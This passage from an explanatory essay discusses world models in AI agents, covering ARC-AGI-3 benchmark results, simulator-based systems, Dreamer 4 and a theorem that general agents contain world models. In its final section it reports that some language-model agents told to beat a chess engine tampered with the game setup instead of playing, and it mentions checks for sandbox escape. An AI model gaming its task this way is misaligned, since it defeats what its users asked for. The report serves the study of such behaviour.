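Part of the weakness came from the test's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did about three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize now reports separately the results that use such provider-specific memory. The December scores in the table come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

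| Model | Date of result | Standard set-up | With the provider's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. With its own memory and at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the next steps of its plan, in a shorthand it had made up for the game.

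When Astra could also run code, it wrote its own simulators and planners. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. Lehrach and colleagues used a similar procedure, except that Astra had no rulebook and had to choose its own experiments.

Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a system that requires a language model to follow this procedure. The model writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests it against everything observed so far, and uses it to plan. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent by itself and 95.35 per cent with Schema. Schema replayed games that had gone badly and kept the better score, which inflated the second figure somewhat but can't explain most of the difference. Tycho, another system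 that tests and plans with an executable model, scored 100 per cent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Adding a simulator to the planning process thus made the same language model competent at more games. If simulators made systems narrow, it should have become competent at fewer. But there are other ways to get a good score. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, had earlier entered an agent that was free to write code as needed. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made that agent worse and that better base models helped.

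These scores also count against a strict version of the rival explanation, under which a system should be competent only at what earned reward in training. The games were new, and the models worked out the rules while playing. However, language models learn to predict text before they are trained with reward. The rival explanation was meant for systems like MuZero, whose models learn from reward throughout, and it may still be right about them. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

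### Simulators learned from video

Other researchers train one large network to predict what a player would see next, then train agents inside it. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap built Dreamer 4 this way in 2025. They used about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, along with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The network first learned to predict the video. The team then added predictions of reward and trained an agent inside the network, without letting it play the real game.

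The agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 actions in the right order, and the agent succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of its attempts, although it reached earlier stages much more often. The model needed action labels for only a small part of the video to learn what the controls do. When the labels came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in the game's two other worlds, which look very different. It had seen those worlds in unlabelled video, so this is evidence that knowledge of actions carries over between places the model has already seen.

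Unlike models of a single game, DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can move through in real time. It keeps that world consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind used such worlds to test SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini that looks at the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 learned from recordings of people playing many commercial games, with descriptions of what they were doing. It could follow instructions in some games it had not trained on and in newly generated worlds. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 had trouble with long tasks and remembered only its recent interactions.

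Training pushes these models, more than MuZero's, to represent things that don't affect a reward. Dreamer 4 must predict the whole picture, so leaving out a cloud counts as an error even if no player needs the cloud. Such a model's breadth comes largely from the breadth of its videos, as the weak form would suggest. Agents trained in it are still limited by their controls and tasks. An agent that walks through a thousand generated landscapes may become good at navigation without its training ever requiring it to represent the machine that generates them.

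### Why broad competence requires a model

Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned how its environment works, whether or not anyone built a model into it. The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and rules that don't change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other.

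The agent receives goals made of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The *depth* n is the largest number of steps in a goal. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its allowed failure rate. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and observe its choices can then work out an estimate P̂ for which

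|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.13 for goals of depth 21 and 0.04 for goals of depth 201. Agents that handle longer goals, or fail less often, must therefore know the environment more accurately.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose an action opens a door 80 per cent of the time, and the agent will try it ten times. The agent can choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times, and its first action shows which it chose. The chance of at most seven openings is 32 per cent and the chance of at most eight is 62 per cent, so a competent agent picks "more than k" when k is seven and "at most k" when k is eight. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens about eight times in ten. The observer can repeat this for every state and action.

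Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices need not reveal these probabilities when a goal has a single step. The agent only has to know which action is best, so it can do well without knowing how often each outcome occurs.

The theorem makes the distinction between agents with and without a model less important for broad systems. An agent designed without a simulator or a learned model must still know what follows from its actions if it is to be good at many long goals. The theorem also implies that an agent that must achieve every goal up to some depth can't ignore any transition, since each one matters to some goal. MuZero, by contrast, has only one goal in each game and can ignore details that don't affect it.

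No existing agent is known to meet the theorem's conditions, and a language model in the real world can't observe the full state of its environment. The theorem also applies only to the environment it describes. An agent could achieve every possible goal on a chessboard, including useless ones like moving a knight in a circle, without having any model of the computer it runs on. The agent's model would have to cover all of chess, so it would be broader than the model of an agent trained only to win, but it wouldn't have to extend beyond chess.

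### When the player can do more than move

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some language-model agents told to beat a chess engine interfered with the game's setup instead of playing. AlphaZero's search could not have represented such an action, so these agents are a clear example of chess players with a wider scope. But they could also act in more ways than a program that can only return a chess move, so the case doesn't show whether their wider scope came from a learned model, from broad training or from these additional ways of acting.

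In Game Arena, similar models can only name a move, so a model that considered interfering with the game would have no way to do it, and the results would look the same as if it had never considered it. An experiment could separate the effect of a simulator from the effect of computer access by giving one language model the same access in every game and a chess simulator to plan with in half of them. If a simulator confines a player, the model should interfere less often in the games where it has one.

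A model that can act more widely doesn't always do so. In some of the ARC-AGI-3 tests, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code in a sandbox. It wrote maze solvers there, and ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out.
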